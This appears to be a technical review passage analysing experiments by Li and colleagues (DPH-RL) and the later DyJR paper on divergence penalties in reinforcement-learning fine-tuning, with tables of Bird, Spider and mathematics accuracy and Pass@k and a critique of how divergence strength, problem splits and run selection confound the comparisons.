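Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,958 problems from Bird, a set of questions to translate into the database language SQL. They tested it on other Bird questions and on Spider, an SQL benchmark with different databases. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding (always picking the most probable next token) and Pass@16. The last column gives these SQL-trained models' average Pass@k on six mathematics tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

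| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL, no split | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Alpha 0.2, split | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
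| Alpha 0.5, split | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.62 |
| Alpha 0.8, split | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.82 |
| Forward KL, split | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| JS, split | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

On Bird, reverse KL and forward KL reach almost the same greedy accuracy, 60.0% and 60.4%, so this is close to an equal-reward comparison. Forward KL shows no advantage on Pass@16, with 71.6% against 71.8% for reverse KL. JS beats reverse KL by 2.8 points on greedy accuracy but by only 0.6 points on Pass@16. Every trained model in the table solves fewer Bird problems in 16 attempts than the starting model.

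Forward KL leads reverse KL on Spider by 5.1 points on Pass@16, but by 6.4 points on greedy accuracy. Pass@16 depends on both accuracy and variety, so a model that is right more often on its first attempt will usually score higher on it too. A rough way to separate accuracy from variety is to take the problems that the greedy answer gets wrong and measure the share that the model solves with 16 samples. On Spider this share is 33% for reverse KL, 37% for forward KL and 34% for JS, against 77% for the starting model. On Bird it is 30%, 28% and 26%, against 57%. By this measure, all three trained models lost a great deal of variety, in similar amounts.

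Li and colleagues trained each method three times on this task and selected the model with the highest Pass@16 on Bird. Selecting on a test score inflates the reported results of any method, especially those whose runs vary most.

### The strength of the pull

The alpha runs use the same split and penalty coefficient (0.01) as forward KL, so they are a cleaner test of the divergence. Pass@16 rises steadily from alpha 0.2 to forward KL, by 2.5 points on Bird and 5.6 on Spider, while greedy accuracy on Bird stays within a point. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that divergences closer to forward KL preserve more diversity.

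But the same coefficient again gives different penalty strengths for different divergences. In DPH-RL, the penalty pulls a stored answer back toward its old probability with a force of $-\eta\,u f'(u)$, where $\eta$ is the coefficient and $u$ is the answer's probability ratio. The table lists this force for an answer whose probability has halved, along with the results for all three JS coefficients Li and colleagues tried.

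| Penalty | Coefficient | Pull at $u=0.5$ (thousandths) | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JS | 0.01 | 1.0 | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| Alpha 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.7 | 69.1 | 80.1 |
| Alpha 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| Alpha 0.8 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 70.4 | 83.6 |
| JS | 0.05 | 5.1 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 10.0 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| JS | 0.2 | 20.3 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

The models' Bird scores rise in exactly the order of their pull, regardless of the divergence, and their Spider scores rise in nearly the same order. The pull depends on the ratio $u$ chosen for the calculation, and the order changes slightly at $u=0.1$. Seven models are also too few to rule out an additional effect of the divergence's shape. Still, the strength of the penalty explains most of the apparent ranking of divergences.

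Li and colleagues varied the coefficient of the reverse KL baseline and settled on 0.01, because above 0.02 it no longer learned better than DAPO. This is probably because a strong penalty on hard problems stops the model from learning to solve them. DPH-RL can use a strong penalty because it applies it only to problems the model has already mastered. The experiments don't include a reverse KL run restricted to the easy problems, which would have shown whether the choice of divergence matters when the split between easy and hard problems is the same.

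Changing how problems were split between reward and replay moved the results further than changing the divergence did. With JS fixed at a coefficient of 0.2, Li and colleagues varied how many of the eight attempts had to be correct for a problem to count as easy. They also tried using every problem for both reward and replay. That version had the highest Pass@16, 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but its greedy accuracy on Bird was 57.4%, below GRPO's. The usual threshold of six gave a Pass@16 of 72.4% on Bird and 84.1% on Spider, and a greedy accuracy on Bird of 62.8%. A single divergence can therefore produce a range of tradeoffs between accuracy and Pass@k.

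Li and colleagues recommend JS with a threshold of eight out of eight, which reached 61.4% greedy accuracy and 73.5% Pass@16 on Bird. This threshold sets aside only 8% of the problems for replay, along with all eight answers to each.

### Forgetting skills outside the training task

The divergences differ most clearly on mathematics after training on SQL. The starting model averaged 60.35, and DPH-RL preserved almost all of its mathematical ability, averaging 60.98 with forward KL and 60.23 with JS. With reverse KL, the average fell to 48.45, below that of the models trained without a penalty. Li and colleagues conclude that reverse KL makes the model concentrate on the training distribution at the expense of everything else.

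The run with alpha at 0.2 makes that explanation doubtful. Its divergence is close to reverse KL, but it uses the split and the stored answers, and it scored 57.90. That score is three quarters of the way from reverse KL's to forward KL's, although an alpha of 0.2 is only a fifth of the way along the scale. Most of the benefit probably comes from replaying correct answers, or from dropping reward training on a quarter of the problems.

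It is also unclear why a reverse KL penalty would cause more forgetting than no penalty at all. The penalty keeps the model closer to the reference model on SQL prompts, which should limit changes elsewhere if it affects them at all. Chance may have contributed, since some of the tests are small. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the model trained with reverse KL solved seven and the model trained with forward KL solved 14.

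### Mathematics training and a 32-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B directly on mathematics. The table shows the accuracy of a single sampled answer and Pass@k, each averaged over seven tests.

| Training | Llama, one attempt | Llama, Pass@k | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 55.1 | 22.3 | 65.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 20.9 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 67.7 |
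| Reverse KL, no split | 20.1 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 68.0 |
| Forward KL, split | 21.3 | 54.4 | 41.4 | 70.4 |
| JS, split | 22.1 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 70.7 |

Qwen's single-attempt accuracy nearly doubled and its Pass@k also rose, so training with checkable rewards doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Llama learned little, and its Pass@k fell under every method.

The Qwen models trained with reverse KL and forward KL score within a point of each other on a single attempt, but forward KL leads by 2.4 points on Pass@k. That lead comes entirely from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, where the forward KL model solved five more of the 60 problems. The differences on the other five tests cancel out. For Llama, about three quarters of forward KL's 4.8-point lead comes from nine problems on two small contests. The tables don't report run-to-run variation for these models, and a model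 can easily solve a few hard problems in one run and miss them in another.

The largest model that Li and colleagues trained was OmniSQL, with 32 billion parameters, which already handled SQL well.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 79.8 | 93.6 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 69.4 | 78.8 | 92.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 69.9 | 79.2 | 91.7 |
| Forward KL, split | 70.4 | 80.8 | 93.3 |
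| JS, split | 70.5 | 81.9 | 93.1 |

Both versions of DPH-RL beat the starting model on Bird, even with 16 attempts, and they forgot less on Spider than GRPO and DAPO did. The experiment supports replaying stored answers over using no penalty, but it has no reverse KL run, so it can't show that another kind of penalty is better than reverse KL. The gains are smaller than for the 8-billion-parameter model, perhaps because this model had less to lose.

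### One buffer, three divergences

A later algorithm, DyJR (dynamic Jensen–Shannon replay), allows a comparison of different divergences on the same stored answers. It saves correct answers from the last eight training steps in a buffer and uses a JS term to penalize the model for making them less likely. The reference is therefore the model's own recent behavior, which changes during training. The main tests in *DyJR* use a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 14,000 mathematics problems and measure average accuracy over six test sets.

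| Variant | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 29.8 |
| JS, coefficient 0.05 (DyJR) | 34.1 |
| Forward KL | 32.5 |
| Reverse KL | 29.4 |
| JS with a fixed reference | 31.7 |
| JS, coefficient 0.01 | 32.7 |
| JS, coefficient 0.2 | 30.9 |

JS scores 1.6 points higher than forward KL and 4.7 points higher than reverse KL. But the team chose the coefficient of 0.05 for JS and apparently reused it for forward and reverse KL. The JS score varies by 3.2 points across three coefficients, which is twice its lead over forward KL. The GRPO and DyJR figures are averages of three runs, and the rest come from single runs.

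The reverse KL result may have a technical cause. DyJR estimates the JS penalty by averaging $f(u)$ over the stored tokens. If it did the same for reverse KL, with $f(u)=u\log u$, the estimate would be lowest at $u=0.37$, so training would push the probability of each stored token down to 37% of its old value. This effect would cancel out in an average over everything the old model might have written, but the buffer holds only correct answers. The penalty would then make the answers it was supposed to protect less likely, which would explain why reverse KL did slightly worse than no penalty.

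The correction term that Wang and colleagues used in their PPO experiments would avoid this problem by moving the minimum to $u=1$. The JS function already has its minimum there.

The choice of stored answers affected accuracy more than the JS penalty did. The team compared the JS penalty with ordinary reward training on the same stored answers, under two rules for filling the buffer. The first rule admitted answers only from problems that the model solved on every attempt. The second started with the same answers, then added correct answers from harder problems until the buffer was full. Switching from the first rule to the second raised accuracy from 30.4% to 34.1% with JS and from 30.1% to 32.6% with reward training. JS led reward training by 0.3 points under the first rule and 1.5 points under the second.

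DyJR also did better than DPH-RL on Spider, with a Pass@16 of 87.3% against 84.1%, and about the same on Bird. The four SQL figures for DPH-RL are identical to those Li and colleagues published for JS, although the DyJR team says it reproduced every baseline. A new training run would almost never match four results to the last decimal, so the comparison doesn't count as an independent replication of the DPH-RL experiment. The two papers also share several institutions, including Fudan University and Griffith University.

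### Counting different solutions

Pass@k doesn't show whether a model can solve a problem in several ways, because a model can raise it by getting better at one method. To test this more directly, Li and colleagues built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles, each with its own opening words, and then trained it with GRPO under a reverse KL penalty or with forward KL. When they sampled 32 answers to each question, most fell into a single style under reverse KL, while forward KL preserved several.

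This result fits the earlier example with two good answers. But Li and colleagues don't give the accuracy of the two models or say whether both used the same split, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the divergence. They also identify each style by its opening words, so the count can't show whether the solutions themselves differ.

The DyJR paper repeats the test with five solution families and 32 answers per question. After GRPO training without a penalty, 95% of questions had answers from only one family. After DyJR training, 89% had answers from at least two.

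Mathematical solutions have no style labels, so the team sampled 16 full solutions to each of 50 problems from three models. GPT-5.6 Sol then grouped the solutions by strategy, with instructions to ignore differences in wording or order of calculation.

| Model | Problems with at least two strategies | Average strategies per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 78% | 2.6 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 12% | 1.3 |
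| DyJR | 58% | 2.2 |

DyJR used more strategies than GRPO and was also more accurate. But the count includes coherent strategies that led to wrong answers. The untrained model used the most strategies and was the least accurate, at 18.6% on the six test sets, so some of its variety came from strategies that failed. The team didn't count strategies for the forward KL and reverse KL versions. These use the same buffer as DyJR, so counting them would have shown whether JS preserves more strategies than either KL divergence.
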